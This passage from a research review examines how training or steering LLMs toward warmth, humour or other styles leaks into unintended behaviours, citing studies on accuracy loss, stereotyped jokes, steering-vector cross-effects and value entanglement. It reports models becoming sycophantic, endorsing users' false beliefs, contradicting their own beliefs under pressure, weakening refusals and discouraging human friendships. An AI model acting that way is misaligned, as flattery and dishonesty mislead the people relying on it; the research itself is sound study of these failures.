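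Response length explains little of the loss in accuracy. Warm responses averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the original models. Each additional 100 characters was associated with 0.32 points less error, so the 143-character difference accounts for about 0.46 points. After adjusting for length, Ibrahim and colleagues still found that error increased by 6.99 points.

As a control, they also fine-tuned Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations with cold responses, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Depending on the model and the condition, cold training changed the error rate by anything from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease. On plain questions, it lowered Qwen-32B's accuracy by 1.2 points, compared with 9.7 for warm training. It raised Llama-70B's accuracy by 7.1 points, whereas warm training lowered it by 4.8.

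The style of the training responses therefore made a large difference. But the improvement in Llama-70B makes the size of warmth's own effect uncertain, because nobody knows what training on neutral rewrites would have done. The comparison is also less exact for GPT-4o, because it needed a lower learning rate for cold training than for warm.

The scoring could exaggerate the Llama models' loss of accuracy, because Ibrahim and colleagues left refusals out of the error rates on three of the four tasks. The original Llama-70B refused 633 of 14,000 medical prompts, and the warm version refused only 50. If the original model mainly refused hard questions, the warm version was scored on a harder set. This can't explain the large losses in Mistral-Small and Qwen-32B, which seldom refused before or after training.

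Finally, they asked models to be warm in a system prompt, without fine-tuning them. Qwen-32B became less accurate in all 18 conditions, by 4.1 points on plain questions. Llama-70B became more accurate in 15 of the 18, by 4.4 points on plain questions, so a warm style doesn't always lower accuracy. It became less accurate in the other three, where the user stated a false belief and also expressed anger, sadness or high stakes. A person would also find it hard to disagree in those cases, so the result fits the original hypothesis.

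### Whether the rewrites contained errors

If GPT-4o removed a qualification or endorsed a user's mistake while making a response warmer, the models could have learned to do the same. Ibrahim and colleagues compared 50 randomly chosen rewrites with the originals. Even if all 50 were accurate, a 95% confidence interval would include error rates of up to about 6%, or roughly 200 responses in the full set. A rate of that order is plausible, because Cheung and Yang (2026) also had GPT-4o rewrite conversations for *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, and when they checked 100 samples by hand, 95 preserved the content.

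Ibrahim and colleagues apparently produced the cold responses by removing the warmth from the warm ones, so any factual errors from the first, warm rewrite would mostly appear in the cold data too. Cold training did little harm, which is some evidence that such errors don't explain the harm from warm training. However, the second rewrite may have removed unjustified agreement along with the warmth. Checking the claims in both versions and training only on pairs whose claims match would test this.

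### A reply with a different control

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (October 2026), Shi, Mehreen and colleagues argued that the warmth study lacked a necessary control, fine-tuning on the same conversations without changing the tone. They rebuilt the dataset with 15,870 conversations and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters each, separately on the original responses and on warm rewrites. Averaged over the three models and over TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA, accuracy fell by 6.3 points after training on the original responses and by 5.9 points after training on the warm ones.

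Shi and colleagues conclude that the root cause is the mismatch between the training conversations and the test questions. They show that small models can lose this much accuracy without any added warmth. This agrees with Hunter and colleagues' finding that traits shift even when the training data target none of them.

Shi and colleagues' control doesn't show that the losses in the earlier study had the same cause. The earlier study's cold control used models with at least 32 billion parameters, so the two controls have no model in common. Shi and colleagues also used ten times as many conversations and twice the learning rate, which could have caused more general damage. Small models may lose accuracy after any training on these conversations, while larger ones may lose it mainly when the responses are warm.

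The tests also differ. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice questions for TruthfulQA and MedQA and exact matching for TriviaQA, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues graded free answers, in which a model can hedge or agree with the user. The reply includes a test of agreement with the user's opinions, but the three models already agreed about 94% to 96% of the time before training, so the test could hardly detect an increase. The tests with emotional users also left out the control without a change of tone.

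Prompts don't change the model's parameters, so they avoid the problem of mismatched training data. Shi and colleagues compared several prompts on GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. They told the model to give direct, accurate answers, to make compassion its highest priority, or, in a prompt taken from the warmth study, to write like the user's closest friend. Another prompt put accuracy before tone but allowed warmth where appropriate. The table shows empathy on mental-health questions, rated from 1 to 5 by GPT-4o, and the other columns show accuracy in per cent.

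| Model and prompt | Empathy | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, direct | 3.67 | 73.2 | 82.0 | 75.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, compassionate | 4.73 | 72.0 | 81.1 | 74.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, closest friend | 4.34 | 62.0 | 80.9 | 73.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, accuracy first | 3.79 | 73.0 | 85.3 | 76.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, direct | 3.47 | 66.4 | 74.3 | 55.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, compassionate | 4.69 | 70.2 | 67.7 | 51.6 |
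| Llama-3.1-8B, closest friend | 4.67 | 69.2 | 57.9 | 42.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy first | 3.78 | 68.0 | 79.9 | 58.6 |

The closest-friend prompt lowered Llama's scores by 16.4 points on TruthfulQA and 12.4 on MedQA, and mismatched training data cannot explain the drop. The compassionate prompt produced the same empathy rating with less than half the loss. In GPT-4o-mini, the compassionate prompt produced more empathy than the closest-friend prompt and lowered the TriviaQA score by only 1.2 points, compared with 11.2. The loss may therefore come more from a close friend's casual manner than from expressions of care. This would fit the idea that a model imitating a kind of writer also picks up that writer's other habits.

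Some of these losses could be formatting problems. An exact-match test can reject a correct answer because it is worded unusually, and Cheung and Yang report that warmth training makes models worse at following multiple-choice formats. The closest-friend prompt raised Llama's score on GSM8K from 39.0% to 64.6%. Shi and colleagues suggest that the prompt's detailed instructions helped the model organize its reasoning.

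### Attempts to train warmth without the loss

The accuracy-first prompt kept both models close to or above their original accuracy, but lost most of the added empathy. Shi and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained on data closer to the tests. They collected 4,803 prompts from ten datasets, including mathematics, medicine and mental-health support, and had GPT-4o answer all of them warmly. After training, the three models lost at most 3 points on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA or MedQA. But the empathy rating rose by only 0.14 points in Llama and 0.09 in DeepSeek-R1, compared with 0.81 and 0.94 after training on the warm ShareGPT rewrites, and it fell in Qwen3. Accuracy may have dropped less partly because empathy changed less, although Shi and colleagues' own empathy classifiers detected more consistent gains.

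The same data also contain evidence that warmth reduces honesty. A second version of the answers matched the tone to the topic, such as firm for correcting users and warm for emotional support. On MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, all three models scored lower when trained on the uniformly warm answers than when trained on the adapted ones, by 7 to 29 points. The size of the effect is uncertain because only 125 MASK examples were used and the firm answers may differ in content as well as tone.

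Reinforcement learning produced a milder version of the trade-off. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained with a reward centred on empathy, its empathy rating rose from 3.59 to 3.92, while its scores on TriviaQA and MASK each fell by about 6 points. The reward included a judge's opinion of accuracy but no check against correct answers. The result comes from a single run with no control for the effects of training on empathetic dialogue.

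Cheung and Yang tried to separate warmth from compliance in the training data. They argue that the two occur together because ordinary warm dialogue seldom shows a model being warm while it refuses something. They rewrote the user's messages to be sceptical and confrontational, and the responses to be warm and calming. Four small models trained on these conversations stayed warmer than the originals and complied with fewer harmful requests. Rewriting only the user's messages also improved safety but produced little or no consistent gain in warmth.

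These results support the view that a style brings its usual context with it, since changing the context changed the side effect. The scoring limits this evidence because it counted phrases like "I'm sorry" as refusals, and a calming style probably uses such phrases more often, whether or not the model then complies. Cheung and Yang also focused on harmful requests rather than factual errors. MMLU scores fell by 1.5 to 3.9 points, so the method didn't fully protect knowledge.

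Ibrahim and colleagues also propose rewarding warmth and accuracy together, and training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as responses from skilled therapists. Whether either remedy would work remains an open question. The second resembles the counterfactual data from the previous section, because the examples would separate kindness from agreement.

### Funny jokes and stereotypes

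*Engagement Undermines Safety* examines jokes from six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The models completed 10,000 joke setups from Reddit, five times each, with a plain request to be funny. They also completed the setups in the styles of 50 famous comedians. The researchers measured stereotypes and toxicity with specialized classifiers and, separately, with a language model as judge. The table gives the average percentage of jokes that each method flagged.

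| Measure | Plain request | Comedian's style |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical, classifier | 54.9 | 59.1 |
| Stereotypical, language model | 57.8 | 58.7 |
| Toxic, classifier | 70.9 | 75.8 |
| Toxic, language model | 34.6 | 39.3 |

The two methods give rates of toxic jokes that differ by a factor of two, although both show an increase of about 5 points. For stereotypes, they give similar levels but different increases. With a comedian's style, the increase was 4.2 points using the classifier and an average of 0.9 points using the language model, which showed a decrease in two of the six models.

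The high starting level is weak evidence about jokes in general, because the researchers took setups from jokes that a classifier had flagged as stereotypical. They kept only the setups that seemed neutral without their punchlines. This ensures that any stereotype comes from the model, but a setup written for a stereotypical punchline may invite another one. The selection affects the plain and comedian conditions equally, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

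Stereotypical and toxic jokes also got higher humour scores. A scoring model trained on Reddit upvotes rated jokes up to 7% higher as stereotyping increased, and the pattern was similar for toxicity. The language model classified 80.9% of strongly stereotypical jokes as "hilarious", compared with 68.7% of those without stereotypes. It gave the same label to 90.5% of mildly toxic jokes and about 62% of non-toxic ones. Across all the jokes, humour had a correlation of 0.10 with stereotyping and 0.21 with toxicity.

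These results depend on the raters as much as on the jokes. Upvotes reflect the taste of one online community, and a learned humour score can reward irrelevant features, as with the classifier that scored brief replies higher. The language model gave all three ratings, so a halo effect could also explain part of the correlations.

A developer who generates several jokes and keeps the funniest would still be selecting for whatever raises the humour score. The highest of five draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation of 0.10 between humour and stereotyping held among completions of the same setup, picking the funniest of five would raise the share of stereotypical jokes from 55% to roughly 61%. But the published correlation combines different setups, and some setups may lead to jokes that are both funnier and more stereotypical.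 The researchers selected the highest-scoring completion for each setup, but then compared humour scores across levels of stereotyping only among the selected jokes, which doesn't measure how much the selection raised stereotyping.

If the models learned the association from text, stereotypical punchlines should be more predictable to them. In the three OLMo models, the average surprise per token fell from 2.83 to 2.76 with stronger stereotypes, which is consistent with this account. In the other three it rose from 2.65 to 2.75, so the evidence from predictability is mixed.

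Adding "without being offensive" to the request reduced stereotypes much more than toxicity. The share of stereotypical jokes fell from 60.9% to 51.6% in one model and to 43.9% in another, while toxicity fell by only 1 to 2 points. The comparison doesn't include humour scores, so the less offensive jokes may also have been less funny.

### Human ratings of satire

*Engagement Undermines Safety* checks the pattern against human judgements using an earlier dataset in which ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a Mistral model had turned serious news headlines into satire. The satirical versions were more often stereotypical than the serious ones. With GPT-4, the share rose from 8.5% to 13.8%. For all three models, the satirical headlines that people had rated as funny were more often stereotypical.

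The sample is small. The published percentages correspond to stereotypes in 25 of 117 funny headlines (21%) and 21 of 158 unfunny ones (13%). The 8-point difference has a 95% interval from about −1 to 17, so chance could explain it. The toxicity results are even harder to interpret, because the judge model marked more than 80% of the original serious headlines as toxic. It may have marked them for unpleasant news rather than hostile language.

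### Which design supports a causal claim

The warmth study compares models trained on the same conversations, with the responses rewritten in different styles. For Qwen-32B and Llama-70B, the warm and cold runs also used identical training settings. This supports the claim that training on these warm rewrites causes more errors than training on the cold ones. The rewrites differ in empathy, informality, validation and possibly factual errors, so the study can't identify which difference causes the extra errors. Training a model on GPT-4o rewrites that keep the original tone would show how much of the gap comes from warmth and how much from coldness.

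The humour study supports the narrower causal claim that asking for a comedian's style raises toxicity, as measured by its raters. It doesn't isolate the effect of humour, because the plain prompt also asks for a funny joke. Some of the comedians are known for offensive material, so imitating them may require some of the added toxicity. The link between humour scores and stereotypes is only a correlation.

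To test whether training for humour causes the leakage, researchers would need to fine-tune one copy of a model on funny completions and another on equally long, unfunny completions of the same setups. The setups should come from ordinary jokes, and people should rate both copies' outputs for humour. If stereotypes increased only in the funnier copy, fine-tuning in general could not be the cause. Fine-tuning a third copy on funny completions that contain no stereotypes would then show whether the model still produces them.

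## Leakage when internal activations are steered

Researchers compute steering vectors from examples, so a vector can pick up unwanted associations, just as a model fine-tuned on warm replies can. But a vector is a single direction in the model's activations, so researchers can measure its overlap with other vectors and subtract the overlap. Several methods for reducing leakage rely on this.

### From contrasting prompts to a vector

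A steering vector is the difference between a model's average activations on prompts that express a behaviour and on prompts that suppress it. Ong and colleagues write about 50 pairs of prompts for each behaviour, with the same request in both prompts of a pair, and record the activations at the last token, at a layer near the middle of the network. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but a example with two shows the calculation. If the average is (3, 2) for prompts that ask for concise answers and (1, 3) for prompts that ask for detailed ones, the difference is (2, −1). Scaling it to length one gives a vector $v$ of about (0.89, −0.45). Adding a positive multiple of $v$ to the activations at every token should make the model more concise, and adding a negative multiple should make it less so.

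The average keeps everything that differs consistently between the two sets of prompts. If the concise prompts are also blunter, the vector will contain some bluntness too.

### Measuring every behaviour against every other

Ong and colleagues built their cross-effect matrix for three open models, using 67 behaviours such as empathy, use of analogies and strictness in refusing requests. They steered each behaviour at five strengths and, at each strength, generated four responses to each of 96 prompts. The prompts covered ambiguous requests, coding, questions about a document, emotional support, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests, so that most behaviours could appear. A judge model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every response on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.

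The rows of the matrix are the steered behaviours, the columns are the measured ones, and each entry is the slope of the measured score against steering strength. Suppose the average empathy scores at strengths −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 are 1.8, 1.9, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.5. The best-fitting line rises by 0.17 points per unit of strength, or 0.68 points over the whole range. Ong and colleagues fit such a line for each prompt and average the slopes.

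Some vectors did not reliably change the behaviour they targeted. The analysis excludes these vectors but still measures how other vectors affect those behaviours. The table counts the side effects that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| Model | Behaviours steered | Pairs tested | Significant side effects | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 52 | 3,432 | 1,124 | 33% |
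| Gemma-3-12B | 52 | 3,432 | 1,676 | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47 | 3,102 | 1,562 | 50% |

Steering one behaviour changed 22 to 33 others on average. In Gemma-3-4B, steering initiative (offering suggestions the user didn't ask for) affected 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent affected only 9. Steering that model towards clear explanations of policy had the largest side effect, raising initiative by 1.09 points.

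Some links follow from the meaning of the behaviours. For example, steering towards minimal answers, which have little room for examples, lowered the use of examples by 0.92 points. But pairs of behaviours that almost never occur together in ordinary responses account for only 12% to 17% of the links, about the same as their share of all pairs, so direct conflicts like this can't explain most of the matrix.

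The scores depend heavily on the judge. A second judge model ranked responses similarly, with a correlation of 0.93. But when one of the researchers rated responses for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, the correlation between their ratings and the judge's reached the planned threshold of 0.70 for only four behaviours. The matrix is better evidence of what language models detect in the responses than of what readers would notice.

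### Elaboration and length

A single pattern, running from elaboration to terseness, accounts for about 64% of the variance in each model's matrix. Responses at the elaborate end show more initiative and include more examples and step-by-step teaching, while those at the terse end are punchier and answer only what the user asked.

Steering may change the length of the response, and the judge may score longer responses differently, much like the length bias in rewards. Ong and colleagues tested this explanation by multiplying how much steering the first behaviour in each pair changes length by how strongly the second behaviour's score depends on length in unsteered text. These products explained 11%, 17% and 19% of the variance in the three models. Those are shares of variance, so they don't mean that length causes up to 19% of the links.

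A pattern that is mostly about elaboration can explain 64% of the variance even though length plays such a small role, as a simplified example shows. Suppose one vector lengthens responses and another shortens them by the same amount. The first raises the score for examples by 0.4 and lowers the score for punchiness by 0.3, and the second does the reverse. In unsteered text, the same increase in length goes with scores 0.2 higher for examples and 0.1 higher for punchiness. One elaboration axis then explains all of the steering effects, but a regression on the length-based predictions explains only 20% of their variance, because length correctly predicts how strongly each vector acts but not which scores change.

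The real matrices look similar. A vector's strength along the elaboration axis correlates with its effect on length at 0.93 or 0.94. The strength of a measured behaviour's response along that axis correlates only weakly with its usual dependence on length (0.14, 0.34 and −0.39). When Ong and colleagues adjusted every score for response length and rebuilt the matrices, the main pattern's share of the variance rose from 56–65% to 71–76%. Steering seems to change what the model includes, and the extra length comes with the extra content. A word limit might therefore do little to stop this leakage.

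The axis explains individual links less well. Between 43% and 50% of the significant side effects lie mostly outside it. In the two Gemma models, it also accounts for less than half of the total squared effect on the four main safety behaviours.

### Effects that differ by direction

In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards uncertainty disclosure made it less thorough. This may be because a thorough answer has room to mention what is unknown, whereas a model that stresses uncertainty may stop before answering fully.

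Such reversals are fairly common. In 18% to 26% of pairs where each behaviour significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs. When Ong and colleagues repeatedly split the prompts into random halves, at least 95% of these pairs kept both signs in both halves, so noise is an unlikely explanation.

Developers often check for side effects by calculating the cosine similarity between two steering vectors. This measure is symmetric, so it gives the same value for thoroughness and uncertainty disclosure regardless of which one is steered. If the side effect reverses depending on which attribute is steered, any symmetric measure will get one of the two directions wrong.

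If 18% to 26% of mutually linked pairs have opposite signs, a symmetric similarity measure that gets one of the two effects right in each of those pairs could still predict 87% to 91% of the signs across all mutually linked pairs. Actual similarity measures did much worse. Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variance in side effects on behaviours held out of the fit, and the best of several adjusted versions explained 23%. Most of the error must therefore come from something other than the sign reversals.

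Similarity to the refusal vector is also a poor safety check, because a vector almost at right angles to it can still weaken refusals. A good check would have a clear positive correlation with a vector's effect on refusals, but the correlations in the three models were slightly negative (−0.22, −0.13 and −0.11), and none differed significantly from zero.

### Forecasting side effects

Ong and colleagues also tried to predict side effects without steering the model. They use a separate direction, called a probe, to represent each measured behaviour. The probe is a linear regression that predicts the judge's score from the activations a few layers after the point of steering. A second regression, $W$, predicts those later activations from the earlier ones. The forecast for steering behaviour $i$ and measuring behaviour $j$ is

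$$\hat M_{ij}=(Wv_i)\cdot r_j$$

where $v_i$ is the steering vector and $r_j$ is the probe. Both regressions need only 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary responses per model, compared with about 128,000 steered responses for the full matrix.

The forecast can have opposite signs in the two directions because it uses different vectors for causing a behaviour and for detecting it. For simplicity, let $W$ leave activations unchanged and use vectors with two numbers:

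| Behaviour | Steering vector | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Uncertainty disclosure | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.5, 1) |

Steering towards thoroughness changes uncertainty disclosure by $1\times0.5+0\times1=0.5$. Steering towards uncertainty disclosure changes thoroughness by $0.6\times1-0.8\times1=-0.2$. The cosine similarity of the two steering vectors is 0.6 whichever one is applied.

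The next table compares the forecast with cosine similarity on behaviours whose measured side effects were not used in fitting. The last two rows cover the 10% of effects that each method predicted to be largest.

| Measure | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with measured effects, cosine | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
| Rank correlation with measured effects, forecast | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.352 |
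| Correct direction, cosine | 66% | 75% | 67% |
| Correct direction, forecast | 68% | 78% | 71% |

The forecast ranked side effects better than cosine similarity in all three models. It predicted their direction correctly 68% to 78% of the time, well above the 50% to 58% from always guessing the more common direction, but only slightly above cosine similarity. When Ong and colleagues compared the two methods on the same pairs, they couldn't distinguish the difference from zero. The forecast also works for behaviours that have no reliable steering vector, which cosine similarity can't cover.

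A developer could use the forecast to decide what to test first, but not to skip testing. The top tenth of its predictions included only 18% to 23% of the largest measured effects, although it got the direction of 90% to 97% of those right. The size of an effect depends mostly on which behaviour is being measured, since some behaviours change easily whichever vector is used.

### Making steering vectors orthogonal

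If two steering vectors overlap, a natural remedy is to make them orthogonal (at right angles to each other). This sense of the word differs from that in the orthogonality score, which compares requested and actual changes in a text. The overlap can be large. In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) found a cosine similarity of 0.46 between the vectors for a casual and an empathetic tone, and −0.45 between those for concise and expert. Adding the first pair pushes the model too far in their shared direction, while the vectors in the second pair partly cancel each other out.

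ORBIT represents each attribute by a plane in activation space and combines the planes into one shared subspace with orthogonal axes. At each token, it checks which of the requested attributes the activation points away from. It then rotates the part of the activation inside the subspace towards those attributes, without changing its length. For example, if two attributes have orthogonal axes and the part inside the subspace is (−3, −4), the rotation turns it into (3, 4) and leaves everything outside the subspace the same.

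In tests on three models, ORBIT strengthened several attributes at once more evenly than the other training-free methods. The main evaluation scores only the requested attributes and the coherence of the text, so it can't show whether other attributes changed. They could change even though ORBIT edits only part of the activation, because later layers process the edited and unedited parts together.

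Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, change how far the activation moves. Ordinary steering pushes every activation by the same amount, wherever it starts. Parametrized steering sets the activation's position along the vector to a chosen value. For a vector $u$ of length one, the new activation is

$$x^{+}=x+\big(u\cdot(t(\alpha)-x)\big)\,u,\qquad t(\alpha)=\frac{1+\alpha}{2}\,\bar a+\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\,\bar b$$

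where $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the average activations with and without the trait. An $\alpha$ of 1 gives the position of the first average and −1 that of the second.

When two traits have overlapping vectors, setting the second trait changes the first. Let the vectors be (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and start from an activation of (0, 0). Setting the position along the first vector to 1 gives (1, 0). Setting the position along the second to −1 then gives (−0.44, −1.08), which moves the first position from 1 to −0.44. Ogasawara and colleagues avoid this by writing the activation as a combination of the two vectors and setting both coefficients together. Coefficients of 1 and −1 give (0.2, −0.6) regardless of the order in which the vectors are added.

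The method was tested mainly on Llama 2 7B Chat, with multiple-choice questions about traits such as seeking power or wealth. For strongly correlated pairs of traits, the tests measured how much one trait's score varied as the strength of the other was changed. This variation averaged 1.508 when the vectors were added and 0.827 with the orthogonal, parametrized version.

Most of that improvement seems to come from setting positions rather than from orthogonality. Without orthogonalization, parametrized steering had an average variation of 0.975 for the trait it set first and 0.355 for the trait it set last. Their mean, 0.665, is lower than 0.827. Orthogonalization mainly made the order of setting the traits irrelevant. For wealth and short-sightedness, whose vectors were already almost orthogonal, the variation fell from 0.571 to 0.227 without orthogonalization and to 0.223 with it.

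Ogasawara and colleagues also tried to make a model warm but not sycophantic. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model favoured the sycophantic or warm answer.

| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| More warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, ordinary addition | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, orthogonal and parametrized | 51.5 | 43.0 |

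Reducing sycophancy lowered warmth by 35 points. Raising warmth hardly changed sycophancy, but sycophancy was already so high that it had little room to rise. The new method restored some of the lost warmth, but warmth was still 18.5 points below its original level. One reason may be that few of the examples used to compute the vectors were warm without being sycophantic.

The method also does little to reduce leakage when a user wants to steer only one trait. Changing one coefficient moves the activation along that trait's original vector, as ordinary steering does, so any effect that vector has on other attributes remains.

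*Controllable and Explainable Personality Sliders for LLMs at Inference Time* addresses interference by computing the steering vectors in sequence. It retrains the probe for each new trait on activations that the vectors for earlier traits have already shifted.

### Geometric and behavioural independence

The example of thoroughness and uncertainty disclosure shows why orthogonal steering vectors can still cause leakage. Removing the thoroughness direction from the uncertainty vector (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0, 0.8). The two steering vectors are now orthogonal, but the corrected uncertainty vector lowers thoroughness by 0.8 instead of 0.2. It also raises uncertainty disclosure by only 0.8 instead of 1.1.

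Removing the side effect requires each steering vector to be orthogonal to the other behaviour's probe. The vector (1, −0.5) raises thoroughness by 1.5 and leaves uncertainty disclosure unchanged, while (1, 1) raises uncertainty disclosure and leaves thoroughness unchanged. These two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.32, so in this example the vectors must overlap somewhat for their effects to be independent. In a real model, this correction would be only as good as the probes, which caused most of the error in the forecasts.

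Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim tested orthogonal vectors directly in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (2026), using the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They steered each trait up and down, and GPT-4o-mini rated the responses from 1 to 5. The table shows the difference in ratings between steering up and steering down, averaged over the five steered traits. The last column gives this difference for the unsteered trait that changed most.

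| Model | Steering vectors | Steered trait | Most affected other trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 3.08 | 3.08 |
| Llama-3-8B | Orthogonal | 3.14 | 2.86 |
| Ministral-8B | Original | 2.40 | 2.62 |
| Ministral-8B | Orthogonal | 2.34 | 2.24 |

Full orthogonalization reduced the largest side effect by only 7% in one model and 15% in the other, leaving it almost as large as the intended change. Fluency also seemed to decline, for instance from 5.0 to about 4.4 with openness steered up, although the baseline scores come from an earlier study.

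These figures probably exaggerate the leakage from gentler steering, because a difference of three points covers most of the scale. A halo effect in the judge could also link the traits. Even so, geometric overlap can't be the main cause of the side effects if removing it makes so little difference. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites a report that adding several vectors works when they are nearly orthogonal. Both findings can be true, because a combination of vectors can produce all the requested traits and still change others.

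In a more controlled experiment, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026, *Behavioral Couplings*) created the association on purpose by training Qwen3.5-9B on documents about invented characters, each with two unrelated behaviours. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. Training on the documents alone did not make the model show either behaviour. But when the researchers steered it towards the rubber-duck style, up to 70% of its responses to questions about friendship discouraged human friendships. The same steering had no such effect on a model that hadn't been trained on the documents.

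Hahm and colleagues then subtracted the direction for discouraging friendships from the rubber-duck vector. The model still discouraged friendships in up to 60% of responses. For the other two characters, the highest rate changed from 60% to 70% and from 90% to 80%. These rates are imprecise because each is the highest across all layers and strengths, apparently with only ten test questions per behaviour. However, the untrained model never showed the second behaviour at any layer or strength, so picking the best setting can't explain the result.

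A likely explanation is that the vector evokes the character and later layers supply the rest of its behaviour. Removing a direction at one layer wouldn't prevent that. A system prompt that requested only the first behaviour also brought out the second in 45% to 56% of responses, so the link isn't specific to activation steering.

### Moral, grammatical and economic value

Overlapping representations can distort a model's judgements even when nobody steers it. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) asked models to rate sentences for morality and for grammar. The sentences described 17 actions, from very good to very bad, each written with four levels of grammatical error. People's ratings of the two qualities were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05, but Qwen2.5-7B's had a correlation of 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model gave a grammar score of 9.29 to a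 grammatically correct sentence about paying for clean water, but −3.77 to "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult", which is also grammatically correct.

A second set of sentences paired the same actions with an object for sale. Many models rated the object as worth less when the action was harmful. The proprietary models judged grammar accurately, but some still made this mistake. For example, GPT-5.4 nano's ratings of economic value correlated at 0.46 with people's moral ratings.

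Moral content distorted the ratings of grammar and price, but grammar and price hardly affected moral ratings. A single similarity between two vectors can't represent this asymmetry either.

To test for a causal link, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya reversed the part of each activation that lay along the moral direction. In Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the correlation between the model's price ratings and actual prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, depending on the layer. Grammar ratings also improved, while ratings of unrelated properties such as the size of animals did not change. So moral information interferes with the model's judgements of price and grammar. It is less clear how the reversal helps. It may have offset moral information that reached the answer through other layers, since turning a moral bonus into an equal moral penalty would not make the ratings more accurate.

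Suppressing the moral direction to improve grammar ratings would be risky, because it also made the model's moral judgements less accurate, which is itself off-target leakage.

### Comparing steering with prompting

Most of these studies use simple vectors, and more elaborate methods might leak less. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* introduces a set of tests called SteerScope and uses it to compare 23 methods on two versions of Gemma 2. The targets are concepts that the response should express. The eleven measures of side effects include language quality, capability, resistance to jailbreaks, social bias and truthfulness.

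No activation method expressed the target concept more strongly than a well-written prompt without larger side effects overall. The table shows results for the smaller model on three measures, each scored from 0 to 2. DiffMean is the difference-of-averages method described above. A-PSR learns its directions by training and adjusts the strength at each token. LoRA fine-tunes a small set of added parameters.

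| Method | Gain in target concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| DiffMean | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

A response that has to mention an unrelated concept will stray from the question, so the request itself causes some loss of relevance. But the prompt produced three times DiffMean's gain with less than half its loss, so much of DiffMean's loss was avoidable. With prompts in four other languages, DiffMean's gain stayed the same, but its losses grew to 0.61 for relevance and 0.58 for fluency. A developer who tests a vector only in English could miss much of the loss in other languages.

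Prompts also cause leakage, as the experiments with style words showed. The overall comparison depends on weighting the eleven side effects equally, and some activation methods did better than the prompt on individual measures. They also let a developer adjust the steering strength continuously and can express a concept more strongly than the prompt did, but the side effects generally grow with the strength.

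*The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (2025) found that aggregate measures can conceal whether steering against social bias works as intended. In models with only general pretraining, steering suppressed stereotypical outputs, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs. The paper suggests that fine-tuning concentrates activations in fewer directions, so that unrelated behaviours overlap more.
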